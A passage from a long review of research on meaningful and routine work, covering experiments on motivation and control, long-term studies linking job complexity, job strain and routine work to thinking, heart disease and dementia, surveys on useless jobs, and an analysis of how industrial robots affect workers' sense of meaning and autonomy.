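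Carpenter and Gong also compared both groups with students who had no strong feelings about the candidates. Working for the preferred candidate raised output by roughly a quarter, while working for the opponent cut it by 43 percent, so the mismatch had the larger effect. Paying students per letter made up for much of this loss. It raised the mismatched students' output from 6.3 letters to 11.8, but the matched students' output only from 14.7 to 16.6.

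Whether workers choose the cause themselves seems to matter much less. Lea Cassar ran three laboratory experiments for *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* (2019), in which workers' effort could generate a donation. Some workers picked the charity, some worked for a charity that another participant had picked, and the rest generated no donation. Workers tried harder when there was a donation, but it made no difference who had picked the charity. The same was true when Cassar recruited only people with strong charitable motives. When employers could let workers choose the charity, workers who were given the choice did not work harder in return. Employers who did not care about the charity themselves offered lower piece rates once a donation was attached, since the workers would try hard anyway, and so kept part of the value of the good cause.

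Koppel and Regner (2019), in *What drives motivated agents*, suspected that workers care less about the cause than about whether their employer shares it. In their experiment, 108 students played employers and workers. The employer offered a wage, and the worker chose an effort level from 0 to 10. Higher effort cost the worker more money and earned the employer more. The employer could give a tenth of the profit to charity. In some rounds the money went to the worker's favourite charity, and in others to the employer's favourite, which the worker could see. Effort was 13 percent higher when the employer gave to charity. Workers tried no harder for their own favourite than for a charity they had not chosen, but they tried harder when they learned that the employer had the same favourite.

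The effect was tiny, however. Koppel and Regner estimate that sharing a favourite charity added 0.28 points of effort at a wage of zero, and that this shrank by 0.0078 for every unit of wage. At the average wage of 27 units, the effect was about 0.07 points, when people typically chose an effort of about 3. That is too small to justify building a company's values programme on it. Carpenter and Gong's result is far larger because a Democrat stuffing envelopes for Romney was working against something she believed in, whereas someone who prefers Unicef does not object to Doctors without Borders.

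The difference matters for externally specified work in general. A clerk usually neither feels strongly committed to an insurer's goals nor strongly objects to them. These experiments suggest that she can work toward such goals without much harm to her effort, even if she had no part in setting them. Her effort suffers when she thinks a goal is wrong, for example when her employer expects her to turn down claims she believes are valid.

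### Keeping the decision

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied what happens when an employer sets a minimum level of performance. In their experiment, the worker starts with 120 units of money and chooses how many to pass to the employer, who receives two units for each one the worker gives up. Before the worker chooses, the employer decides whether to impose a minimum, such as 10 units.

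Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum of 10 than when they were free to choose, although a purely selfish worker would give exactly 10 under the rule and nothing without it. Those who reacted badly said they saw the rule as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy.

As an invented example, suppose generous workers give 30 units when left free but only 10 under a rule that requires at least 10, while selfish workers give nothing unless forced. The rule then loses the employer 20 units from each generous worker and gains 10 from each selfish one, so the employer benefits only if more than two-thirds of workers are selfish. A manager who has had a few bad experiences may well believe that they are, and once the rule is in place she will never see evidence to the contrary, because everyone gives 10.

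Other researchers have had trouble finding effects as large as the original ones. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated one version of the game and subtitled their note "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2025), in *Hidden costs of control*, reported four later repetitions. These largely confirmed that some workers hold back when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel what the employer gained from the minimum. The setting also matters, as the hidden cost disappeared in one variant of the game when the minimum bound both sides. Evidence for a hidden cost is weaker still outside the laboratory. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little sign that control backfired. Workers there repaid good treatment, but they worked hardest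 when their reward depended on results.

So control probably reduces effort for some people, but only slightly on average. Effort is an incomplete measure of the harm to workers, though, because someone may resent a quota and still meet it because they need the pay.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured how much money people will give up to keep a decision. People usually want control because they expect to decide better, or because they distrust whoever would decide in their place, so the experiment had to separate these motives from the value of control itself. The researchers first let participants choose between making a decision themselves and handing it to a partner, and found the terms at which each participant was indifferent. Keeping and delegating each amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later they offered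 participants the same two gambles with no decision attached, and asked how much certain money each was worth to them.

The gamble that participants demanded in return for giving up the decision was worth about 17 percent more, on average, than the gamble they faced by keeping it. If people cared only about the money, the two would have been worth the same. Most participants were willing to give up some expected earnings to keep the right to decide.

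This is the cleanest evidence in this area that autonomy has a value of its own. But it concerns a whole decision that affects the decider's own income, and people may care less about choosing the order in which they answer emails. If the result carries over to jobs, a clerk whose say over claims passes to a machine loses something even when the machine decides better and her pay stays the same.

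### Controlling and informative judgement

In *Effects of External Evaluation on Artistic Creativity* (1979), Teresa Amabile studied the effect of expecting to be judged afterwards, rather than having a standard imposed in advance. She asked 95 women students to make paper collages and told some of them to expect experts to evaluate the results. Artists who did not know which students expected this then rated all the collages for creativity. Students who expected evaluation made less creative collages, unless they had received specific instructions on what would count as creative, in which case they scored well.

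The exception may have occurred because a clear standard removes the anxiety of being judged, since people know what the judge wants. Or the instructions may have turned an open task into one of following directions on how to be creative. Either way, making collages is a poor model of most routine work. In the letter-searching experiment, people who expected their work to be checked did more of it, probably because the task involved no originality that being judged could reduce.

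Deci and Ryan's distinction between controlling and informative judgement explains much of this. A judgement is informative when people learn from it how well they did and how they could do better, and can decide what to do about it. It is controlling when someone uses it to push them towards a particular behaviour. The same fact can serve both purposes. A call-centre agent learns something when she sees that her average call lasts six minutes and can compare that with last month's average. If the figure turns red at five minutes and her supervisor gets a message, she is under pressure. In laboratories, researchers have made praise controlling just by adding that the person did as they *should*.

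In a 2001 experiment by Christina Shalley and Jill Perry-Smith, people who expected an informative evaluation of their solutions to a problem were more creative, and more interested in the work, than people who expected a controlling one.

The largest body of evidence concerns rewards, which imply a judgement. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999). In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, and some receive a reward. The experimenter then leaves them alone with the puzzle and an alternative, such as a magazine, and measures their intrinsic motivation by how long they continue with the puzzle without a reward.

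Researchers compare effects across such studies in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Rewards for taking part lowered the free time people spent on the puzzle by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. An effect of 0.40 means the average rewarded person spent less time on the puzzle than about two-thirds of the unrewarded people. Praise raised the free time people spent on the puzzle by 0.33 standard deviations. This fits the theory, because praise mostly conveys information about competence, while a reward for taking part conveys none. But praise delivered in a controlling way lowered motivation in the few experiments that tried it.

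Five years earlier, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had pooled 96 experiments and found little overall harm from rewards. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied that the earlier analysis had misclassified some experiments and mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, where people had no interest to lose. Cameron and Pierce answered in 2001 with Katherine Banko, in a larger analysis subtitled *The Myth Continues*. They found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. On interesting tasks, rewards did harm when they were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to how well people performed, but did no harm, or even helped, when they depended on reaching a standard.

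The two camps were arguing partly about average effects. They agreed that praise usually helps, and that promising people a prize for merely doing something they already enjoy tends to make them enjoy it less. They disagreed mainly about rewards for good performance. Neither side disputes the most important point for repetitive work, that rewards do little damage to motivation when the task is boring to begin with. A bonus for speed is therefore unlikely to make a data entry clerk less motivated, while a bonus for the number of articles written might do some damage to a journalist's motivation.

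Information about performance can also discourage people if it is bad news. Iwan Barankay hired people on Mechanical Turk to label images and told some of them how they ranked against the others. Those who learned their rank were less likely to come back for more work. Half the people who receive a ranking learn that they are in the bottom half, and they get no advice on how to improve.

Many employees are now judged most often through continuous measurement by computer. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that such monitoring improves performance, and they found that it raises stress whatever form it takes. Workers had better attitudes where the employer was open about the monitoring and it was less intrusive. The stress finding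 suggests that being watched is stressful in itself, so well-designed feedback may not solve the problem, although openness may make the monitoring easier to accept.

Ariely and colleagues are more hopeful. Based on their experiment in which students searched for letters on a sheet of paper, they propose that supervision can raise morale if workers see it as interest in them. In that experiment, though, a person took the sheet, looked at it and put it in a folder. Workers monitored through a dashboard have little reason to see the monitoring as interest in them.

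### How far a few minutes can stand for a job

Nearly all these experiments measure when people stop working. The student building Lego figures and the online worker labelling tumour cells could leave at any point, but Theo could not leave work just because his fourth call seemed pointless. In a salaried job with fixed hours, a loss of purpose has to show up in other ways, such as careless work, sick days, bad moods or resignation. Chandler and Kapelner's workers who kept labelling but clicked less accurately are probably the closest match to a bored employee in any of these studies, but they were also the only group whose carelessness had no consequences.

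The stakes were also small. Chandler and Kapelner paid their workers $789 in total, or about 32 cents each. They expect their findings to carry over to temporary jobs and piecework but not to long-term employment or the choice of an occupation. Small stakes could make the experiments overstate or understate the effects of pointless work. A person who needs the money may put up with tasks that a Harvard student would drop, and Carpenter and Gong found that modest piece rates can quickly overcome a dislike of the goal. But the harm may build up in a worker who spends years on such tasks rather than an afternoon.

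Cnossen and Nikolova have a more basic objection. Experimenters vary the meaning of a task for a few minutes, but in Cnossen and Nikolova's view a whole job becomes meaningful over time, through autonomy, competence and good relations with other people. They doubt that keeping or destroying someone's output can create or remove that kind of meaning. This seems right, but it doesn't make the experiments useless. If a clerk's tasks feel pointless one after another, that probably affects how she sees the job, even if nobody has yet shown how.

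The samples in these experiments are narrower than the claims people base on them. One exception is *Money or meaning?* (2021), a labour-supply experiment in Germany by Iris Kesternich, Heiner Schumacher and colleagues, which drew participants from both a large household survey and the unemployment register. Among the third or so of survey participants who said meaning was very important in a job, a meaningful version of the task lowered the pay they demanded by about 18 percent. Among the unemployed, it raised the pay they demanded by about 14 percent. Kesternich and colleagues suggest fairness and norms about work as possible reasons. Someone out of work might feel, for instance, that a task that matters should come with a proper wage. If so, offering meaning instead of money will work best for employers when people already have a job.

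This research includes almost nothing on self-worth. Chandler and Kapelner asked workers whether the task gave them a sense of accomplishment. American workers who knew its purpose rated this 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale, while the difference in India was marginal. Ariely and colleagues measured how many Lego figures and sheets of paper participants completed. They did not ask the students whose figures were taken apart in front of them how they saw themselves afterwards, though an hour's work for $11.52 would probably have changed that little.

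## Long-term studies and surveys of repetitive and low-control jobs

Long-term studies can test Smith's claim about a lifetime of simple operations if they separate a job's effects on people from the traits that led them into it.

### Does a job change how people think?

The American sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler ran the best-known long-term study. Interviewers questioned 3,101 employed men across the United States in 1964, and 687 of them again in 1974. Kohn and Schooler wanted to know how a job's substantive complexity, meaning how much thought and independent judgement the work requires, relates to a person's intellectual flexibility.

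To measure flexibility, interviewers asked people for all the arguments they could think of for and against cigarette commercials on television. They also asked how to choose between two sites for a hamburger stand, where a good answer weighed likely sales against costs. They had people look for shapes hidden in patterns, counted how often people simply agreed with whatever statement they heard, and rated how intelligent each person seemed. This rating could be biased, since an interviewer who has just heard that someone is a manager may think them more intelligent. But Schooler, Mulatu and Oates (2004) report in *Occupational Self-Direction, Intellectual Functioning, and Self-Directed Orientation in Older Workers* that the measure as a whole correlated at 0.87 with one built from standard mental tests.

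Men in complex jobs were more intellectually flexible, either because demanding work had made them so or because employers had given it to men who were already flexible. Because the men were interviewed in both 1964 and 1974, researchers can in effect compare those who were equally flexible in 1964 but held different jobs. If the men in more complex jobs were more flexible by 1974, their work probably contributed. Researchers can also compare men whose 1964 jobs were equally complex, to see whether the more flexible ones had moved into more complex ones by 1974.

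Kohn and Schooler (1978), in *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility*, found that complex work made men more intellectually flexible and that flexible men moved into more complex work. The job's effect on a man's flexibility was about a quarter as large as the effect of his own flexibility ten years earlier, which is substantial because flexibility barely changed over the decade once they corrected for measurement error. Flexibility had a larger effect on the complexity of a man's job, but that effect took years to appear. Because of this selection, a simple comparison of clerks with managers would greatly exaggerate the jobs' effect on them.

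In 1994 and 1995 interviewers returned again. Only 244 people were still working and willing to talk: 166 of the men and 78 women who had joined the study in 1974 as their wives. Schooler and colleagues studied "occupational self-direction", which combines complexity with freedom from close supervision and from routine. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in self-direction raised flexibility by about half a standard deviation. The effect of flexibility on the job was small and could have been chance. The 1978 analysis had found the opposite balance. Perhaps the result changed because people in their fifties and sixties have mostly stopped moving between jobs. The effect of flexibility on the job did reappear when the researchers split the sample by age, and *The continuing effects of substantively complex work on the intellectual functioning* (Schooler, Mulatu and Oates,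 1999) had also found influence in both directions. With only 244 people, the exact balance is very uncertain.

The 2004 estimates also depend on the assumption that a person's 1974 job could affect their thinking in 1994 only through the job they held in 1994. Schooler and colleagues needed this assumption to estimate the effects of work on thinking and of thinking on work at the same time, and they acknowledge that the result mixes quick effects with slow ones. A more serious problem is ability that the interviews failed to measure. If a woman was sharper in 1974 than her answers about hamburgers suggested, and had a demanding job because of it, her later scores will appear to be an effect of the job.

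Jobs with little self-direction affected people's values as well as their reasoning. People in these jobs became more inclined to rank obedience first among the things to teach children, and to think that what happened to them was out of their control. These attitudes also influenced how much self-direction people had in their jobs. The sense of having no control is the closest this research comes to measuring self-worth, and the finding suggests that people whose boss decides everything at work may come to expect little control over the rest of their lives.

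The combined measure can't separate the harm done by each feature, though, because it puts Taylor's close supervision and Smith's repetition into one score. It measures routine with a single rating of how repetitive and predictable the work was. So we can't tell from it whether a clerk with dull tasks and a relaxed boss would fare better than one with varied tasks and a boss who watches her closely.

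If the findings hold, small differences between workers should grow, because people in simple jobs gradually lose some of the flexibility that would have got them better ones. Software that took over a clerk's decisions and left her only the approvals could start the same process, but no study has followed clerks in that position for ten years. Intellectually demanding hobbies are a partial remedy. In the same interviews, Schooler and a colleague found that such hobbies improved older people's thinking, whether or not those people had a job.

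### Low control and heart disease

Medical researchers have studied many more people and measured an outcome that doesn't depend on an interviewer's impression. Whitehall II, a study that began in 1985, made low control famous. *Social inequalities in multimorbidity, frailty, disability, and transitions to mortality* reports that it started with 10,308 British civil servants aged 35 to 55, from clerks and support staff to senior administrators. They worked in offices for one employer, so poverty and dangerous work could explain little of the difference in health between the highest and lowest ranks.

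In 1997 Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues reported that civil servants who had little control over their work at two examinations, three years apart, had almost twice the odds of new heart disease as those who had a lot of control both times. Low control also predicted disease when personnel managers, rather than the civil servants themselves, assessed the jobs. Some of the cases were self-reported chest pain, which is weaker evidence than a hospital record.

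The effects of low control are hard to separate from those of class. A civil servant's grade reflects education and income as well as status, and people in lower grades have less control. Among 528 Whitehall II participants in *Socioeconomic Status and Subclinical Coronary Disease in the Whitehall II Epidemiological Study*, those in lower grades also had more money worries, smaller social networks and more hostility. Low control may therefore be a sign of a low grade and have no effect of its own. Bosma and colleagues adjusted for grade, and the link between low control and illness remained. But if low control is one of the ways in which a low grade makes people ill, adjusting for grade removes part of the real effect.

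Most later work has tested Karasek's combination of high demands and low control, known as job strain. *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) pooled the individual records of 197,473 workers from 13 European cohorts, including Whitehall II. About 15 percent had job strain. Over an average of seven and a half years, 2,358 people had a first heart attack or died of coronary disease. After adjustment for age and sex, the rate was 23 percent higher among people with job strain than among those without it, or roughly 19 cases a year per 10,000 workers instead of 15. In Whitehall II alone, the rate was 45 percent higher.

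Part of that gap is publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The figure was 43 percent in the three cohorts with previously published results on the subject and 16 percent in the ten without. Adjusting for social class cut the overall figure from 23 to 17 percent. Class does not seem to explain all of the raised risk, because Kivimäki and colleagues also found it within the high, middle and low classes separately. Leaving out disease in the first three years, when an undiagnosed illness might have made work feel harder, raised the figure to 31 percent.

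They also worked out what share of all cases job strain would account for if it truly caused disease. With *f* as the share of workers exposed and *HR* as the ratio of the two rates, the share is

*f*(*HR* − 1) / [1 + *f*(*HR* − 1)]

which gives 0.153 × 0.23 / (1 + 0.153 × 0.23), or 3.4 percent. The equivalent figure for smoking is 36 percent.

A more sceptical review, *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* (Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues, July 2026), included only studies that adjusted for some measure of class and did not rely on participants' own reports of heart disease. The risk of heart disease was 14 percent higher with job strain, 10 percent higher with low control alone, and 3 percent higher with high demands alone, though the figure for demands could easily be due to chance. So if only one of Karasek's two factors, demands and control, matters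 for the heart, it is probably control.

The excess risk from job strain was 18 percent when workers described their own jobs and 6 percent when researchers assigned each worker a typical score for the occupation. The review also covers a study of 1.6 million Danish employees, in which job strain predicted heart attacks after adjustment for income, but not after further adjustment for education. Overadjustment is unlikely to explain that result, because most people finish their education before they start the job, so the job cannot have affected their education.

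The dispute continued in September. Lavigne-Robichaud, Landsbergis and colleagues (2026), in *Job strain and ischemic heart disease*, replied that 14 percent is probably too low, because giving everyone in an occupation the same score hides the differences between them and tends to make any effect look smaller. They also objected to comparing strained workers with everyone else, because that group includes people in passive jobs, with low demands and low control, who may also be at higher risk of heart disease. They cited a cohort study designed to avoid such problems, which attributed 18.2 percent of new heart disease to job strain. Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026), in *Lavigne-Robichaud et al*, answered that it is premature to argue about the size of an effect before establishing that it exists, and that other researchers had found similar results whichever comparison group they used.

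Both sides accept that the evidence is observational, and no one has completed a large workplace trial. A small effect on heart disease seems more likely than none, because stress is known to raise blood pressure and the association persists within classes. But heart disease is a fairly weak main argument against low-control work. The more important harms, if they exist, are probably to mood, thinking and self-respect, which hospital records don't capture.

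### Routine work and dementia

The same demand-control questions gave a clearer result for dementia. *Cognitive stimulation in the workplace, plasma proteins, and risk of dementia* (Kivimäki, Walker and colleagues, 2021) followed 107,896 people in seven cohorts for an average of almost 17 years. It classed jobs with both high demands and high control as stimulating, and jobs with neither as unstimulating. Each year, dementia appeared in 4.8 of every 10,000 people in stimulating jobs and 7.3 of every 10,000 in unstimulating ones. The rate was 23 percent lower in stimulating jobs after adjusting for age and sex, and 18 percent lower after also adjusting for education, smoking, drinking, heart disease and other risks.

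About 8.8 percent of the people in stimulating jobs had developed dementia by the age of 80. Those in unstimulating jobs reached the same share 1.7 years earlier, at 78.3. People whose jobs had high control without high demands, or the reverse, did no better than people with neither. Having control over undemanding work may therefore not be enough to delay dementia, though the study's categories are crude.

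Scoring jobs by occupation weakened the association with heart disease but not the one with dementia. In the largest cohort, the researchers scored each person by the share of people in their occupation who reported stimulating work, from 0 percent for booking clerks to 62 percent for city mayors and other top administrators, and updated the score when people changed jobs. This removes the worry that pessimists describe their jobs badly, but mayors and booking clerks differ in many other ways. Kivimäki and colleagues could not rule out childhood IQ as an explanation, which is a serious gap because Kohn and Schooler found that able people drift into complex work.

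A Norwegian team measured routine more directly. In *Occupational Cognitive Demands and Risk of Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia*, Strand, Edwin and colleagues (2023) reconstructed how routine the occupations of 7,003 people over 70 had been from their early thirties to 65. Edwin and the team published the full results in 2024. According to the neurologist Molano's summary (2024), after the team adjusted for education, only people with the most routine careers still had a significantly higher risk of dementia, and that difference also lost significance after further adjustments. Medical Xpress' *Occupations that are cognitively stimulating may be protective against later-life dementia* (2024) adds that the team could not distinguish between people in the same occupation or allow for changes in jobs over time. The routine scores came from O*NET, an American database, so they describe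 what each occupation involves in the United States rather than in Norway.

These studies concern the effects of decades of routine work, and people who retired in 2010 did that work with typewriters, ledgers and early computers. The studies give some reason to worry about jobs that demand little thought, but they cannot show whether checking a machine's output for thirty years would be such a job.

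### How many people think their job is useless?

In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), the anthropologist David Graeber described a different problem, paid employment "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the person doing it cannot justify it, although they have to pretend otherwise. His examples included assistants hired to make a boss look important, staff who produce reports nobody reads, and managers who supervise people who don't need supervision. He did not include jobs such as cleaning just because they were hard or badly paid, since he thought they were usually useful. He expected to find pointless jobs mainly in finance, administration, marketing and management, and thought their number was growing.

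Graeber argued that a person whose work makes no difference loses part of the basis for having a self. He drew on the psychologist Karl Groos, who had observed that infants are delighted to discover that they can make things happen. His statistical evidence came largely from a 2015 poll by the British company YouGov, in which 37 percent of workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

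Larger surveys have found much lower figures than that. Robert Dur and Max van Lent's *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019) used answers from about 100,000 workers in 47 countries. About 8 percent thought their job was not useful to society, and another 17 percent were unsure. The share had not risen over time. Dur and van Lent considered several causes, including bad management, harmful industries and the splitting of work into small pieces.

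In *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2022), Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell used the European Working Conditions Survey, which Nikolova and Cnossen also used for their index of meaningfulness. In 2015 only 4.8 percent of workers said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, down from 7.8 percent in 2005. The survey also contradicted Graeber's list of useless occupations, since refuse collectors and cleaners were more likely to feel useless than office staff. People who felt useless did have worse well-being, as Graeber said, but Soffia and colleagues attributed the feeling to disrespectful managers, too little time to do the job well, and no chance to use one's own ideas. They interpreted this as alienation in Marx's sense, in which a useful job feels useless because of how the employer runs it.

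Simon Walo's *'Bullshit' After All?* (2023) found more support for Graeber among 1,811 American workers. About 19 percent said their work never or rarely gave them a feeling of being useful and having a positive impact on society. Among people with similar working conditions, those in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to give that answer, and managers and office assistants were also more likely to. Bad working conditions mattered as well, so both explanations can be partly true.

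Much of the disagreement comes from the questions.

| Survey | What it asked | Share giving a negative answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2015 | Does your job make a meaningful contribution to the world? | 37% said no |
| Walo, United States, 2015 | How often do you feel useful and feel you have a positive impact on society? | 19% never or rarely |
| Dur and van Lent, 47 countries, 1989 to 2015 | Is your job useful to society? | 8% disagreed |
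| Soffia and colleagues, European Union, 2015 | How often does your job give you the feeling of doing useful work? | 4.8% rarely or never |

YouGov asked about contributing to "the world", which is a very high bar. An insurance clerk who settles a claim for a flooded kitchen can sincerely say that her job contributes little to the world and that it often feels useful, because the customer got a new kitchen. YouGov also offered only yes, no and don't know, which forces people with mild doubts to choose a side, whereas a scale from never to always lets them answer "sometimes". Results also depend on which answers are counted. *What makes work meaningful?* (2026), from the Institute for the Future of Work, reports that only 1 to 3 percent of 5,465 British workers in 2024 never had feelings such as doing useful work or doing a job well, but that figure leaves out everyone who answered "rarely".

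These surveys make it very unlikely that a third of workers think their jobs are pointless. A fairer estimate is between 5% and 20%. The surveys can't establish whether a job is actually useless, which was Graeber's main interest. He trusted workers to know, but refuse collectors who feel useless are plainly wrong about their work, and people who have to pretend to their boss that their job is useful may also pretend to an interviewer.

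### What goes with meaningful work, and why surveys exaggerate it

Nikolova and Cnossen used three rounds of the European survey, from 2005 to 2015, to study which job features are associated with finding work meaningful. They report that autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs in self-determination theory, explain about 60 percent of the variation in meaningfulness. Relatedness, meaning good relations with colleagues and bosses, mattered most. Together, the three were about 4.6 times as important as pay, benefits, career prospects, job security and working hours combined. Workers who rated their jobs ten points more meaningful on a 100-point scale missed about one fewer day of work a year and planned to retire two and a half years later.

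British data look similar. IFOW reports that 29 percent of workers with supportive managers always felt they had done a job well, against 8 percent of those with unsupportive ones. Among people who could use their skills, 42 percent always felt they were doing useful work, against 16 percent of those who had little chance to. Pay barely correlated with meaningfulness. People in caring jobs and skilled trades scored highest for meaningfulness, and sales and customer service workers were among the lowest.

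The weakness is that each worker rated both the conditions and the meaning of their job in one sitting. A cheerful person tends to rate the boss, the freedom and the meaning of the job a little higher, and someone who has had a terrible week rates everything lower. This creates a correlation between the ratings even where the jobs are identical.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose real autonomy and real meaningfulness correlate at 0.3, so that autonomy explains 0.3², or 9 percent, of the variation in meaningfulness. Suppose also that each person's general outlook shifts both answers by the same amount, and that the variance of outlook is half that of real autonomy or real meaningfulness. The answers then correlate at (0.3 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.53, and autonomy seems to explain 28 percent of the variation.

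A bad mood doesn't change the pay on a payslip. If the true correlation between pay and meaningfulness is 0.2, pay explains 4 percent of the variation in meaningfulness. Outlook adds noise to the meaningfulness answers, which lowers the correlation to 0.2 / √1.5, or 0.16, so pay seems to explain less than 3 percent. Autonomy was really a bit over twice as important as pay, but the survey makes it look more than ten times as important.

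The questions also overlap somewhat. Half of the meaningfulness index is the feeling of work well done, which is close to what self-determination theory calls competence. Finding that people who feel competent at their jobs also report this feeling therefore adds little to our understanding of what makes work meaningful.

Autonomy and colleagues may still matter. The experiment in which people gave up money to keep a decision did not have this problem, and it also suggests that autonomy matters. But 60 percent is probably an upper limit, and the contrast with pay is probably exaggerated. The weak link with pay may also have another cause. If nurses and charity workers accept lower wages because they value the work, pay and meaning will look unrelated across jobs, even if a raise would make any one of those workers feel more appreciated.

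### People who work for the wage

Many people say they don't want meaning from work, or that it isn't the main thing they want, although all of the above assumes they do. In the 1960s John Goldthorpe and colleagues interviewed British manual workers and found that some took an instrumental view, in which work was a way to pay for life outside it. Nikolova (2025), in *Work Orientations and Economics*, traces the later version of this idea, which sorts people's attitudes to work into three kinds. People with a job orientation work for the money, those with a career orientation work for promotion and status, and those with a calling work because the work itself matters to them.

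Amy Wrzesniewski and colleagues first measured how people relate to their work in 1997, among 196 non-academic university employees. Each employee read three short portraits of workers and rated how closely each resembled them. About a third matched each portrait best. The 24 administrative assistants split in the same way, although they had the same occupation. If that holds more widely, giving every clerk in an office the same redesigned job will please some and leave others indifferent. But 24 people is a very small sample, and when Nikolova tried the portraits on a large Dutch sample, the results were noisy and inconsistent.

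The three kinds also overlap. Nikolova's example is a truck driver who drives mainly for the income but comes from a family of drivers and believes that moving goods is worthwhile. In the Dutch data, job and calling were only moderately related, which suggests that a person can have a good deal of both, though some psychologists treat them as opposite ends of one scale. Other researchers add people who work mostly for companionship or to keep busy.

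People with a pure job orientation, who want only the wage, seem to be the exception to most theories of harmful work, because a script and a quota might do them little harm. But their attitude may be a result of the job. Nikolova and Cnossen note the criticism that workers can adapt to poor conditions and learn to be satisfied with them, and workers could lower their hopes in the same way. Callings faded among amateur musicians over seven years, and among most of a group of Chinese students as they moved from university into work. Another study found that orientations held steady, but it covered only six months, and Nikolova writes that nobody has yet studied systematically how far the work environment shapes them.

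The other reason comes from the long-term studies. Kohn and Schooler did not ask whether men wanted complex work. If simple, closely supervised jobs make people's thinking less flexible, they may have this effect even on someone who expected only money from the job and would truthfully tell a survey that it suited him.

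## Industries that adopted robots

Kohn and Schooler recorded what men did at work, but not when a machine took over part of it. The records for industrial robots are better. The International Federation of Robotics, the manufacturers' trade association, has counts by country and industry going back to 1993. The counts cover only machines that firms can reprogram for different jobs, such as arms that weld car doors or pack boxes, so they exclude conveyor belts. Economists have combined these counts with surveys of workers, which makes robots the best-measured earlier wave of automation.

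Some industries adopted far more robots than others. Across 20 European countries in 2020, the vehicle industry had 629 robots for every 10,000 workers, food and drink had 74, and construction had about one.

### Robots and the meaning of work

Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, matched robot counts for 14 industries in those countries to about 26,000 workers who answered the European Working Conditions Survey in 2010, 2015 or 2021. They measured meaningfulness with the same two questions as Nikolova and Cnossen's earlier study, and autonomy by workers' control over the order, method and speed of their tasks. They scaled both measures to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. They also calculated how many robots per 10,000 workers each person's industry had added over four years.

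Workers in industries that added more robots reported less meaning and less autonomy, even after adjustment for age, education, occupation and hours. But a simple comparison like this can understate or overstate the harm robots do. A car maker with plenty of orders may buy robots and also treat its staff better, which would hide any harm from the robots. Another firm may automate because its jobs were already so dull that nobody wanted them.

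An instrumental variable is meant to solve this problem. It is an outside influence that changes how many robots an industry adopts but has no other connection with how its workers feel. Nikolova and her co-authors used the number of robots that the same industry had added in the other countries. When robot arms get better at welding, car makers everywhere buy more of them, so purchases in Germany and Spain help predict purchases in France. But a good year or a dispute at a French plant should not affect how many robots Spanish plants buy.

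The researchers first predict each industry's new robots from purchases in the same industry abroad. They then compare workers' answers with the predicted number instead of the actual one, which leaves out purchases firms made for local reasons. For each unit on the study's robot scale, the loss of meaningfulness was 0.46 points, compared with 0.26 when using actual numbers, and the loss of autonomy was 0.50 points, compared with 0.17. The comparison using actual numbers may therefore have understated the harm, as it would if thriving firms both bought more robots and looked after their workers better.

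The method fails if something else affects the same industry in every country at once. If car makers across Europe were moving work abroad while they bought robots, foreign robot purchases would predict lower morale in France for reasons unrelated to French robots. When Nikolova and colleagues adjusted for how easily firms could move an industry's work abroad, both losses shrank by about a third. They also acknowledge that the instrument does not correct for workers choosing an industry because of what they want from a job.

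A more serious weakness seems to be that the analysis adjusts for country and year but not for permanent differences between industries. The 14 industries include education and research as well as car plants, and car work may always have felt less useful than teaching. Vehicle makers buy the most robots in nearly every country, so the instrument does not remove this difference, and adjusting for occupation removes only part of it. Average scores for meaning and autonomy within each industry also stayed fairly stable from survey to survey, although the number of robots rose severalfold. Some of the estimated loss therefore probably reflects which industries buy robots rather than the effect of the robots.

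### How a small effect becomes a large one

Nikolova and her co-authors report that doubling robot adoption lowers meaningfulness by 0.9 percent and autonomy by 1 percent. Raising the food industry's adoption to the vehicle industry's level would, they report, lower them by 6.8 and 7.5 percent respectively. The larger figures are the smaller ones multiplied by 7.5, because going from 74 robots to 629 is an increase of 750 percent.

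This multiplication assumes that every extra percent does as much harm as the first. The equation they estimated works differently:

Meaningfulness = constant − 0.459 × IHS(R) + adjustments

R is the number of robots the industry added per 10,000 workers over four years. IHS is the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(R + √(R² + 1)), which behaves almost exactly like a logarithm except when R is very small. The researchers chose it because it also works for industries that added no robots or got rid of some. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of R does the same harm, so going from 10 to 20 matters as much as going from 100 to 200.

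A doubling adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the scale. That lowers meaningfulness by 0.459 × 0.69 = 0.32 points, which is 0.6 percent of the average score of 50. An increase from 74 to 629 is just over three doublings, so it lowers meaningfulness by about 1 point, or 2 percent.

| Change in robots | Published loss of meaningfulness | Loss implied by the equation | The same loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
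| Doubling | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| Average rise, 2005 to 2020 (389%) | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.07 |
| Food industry to vehicle industry's level | 6.8% | 2.0% | 0.10 |

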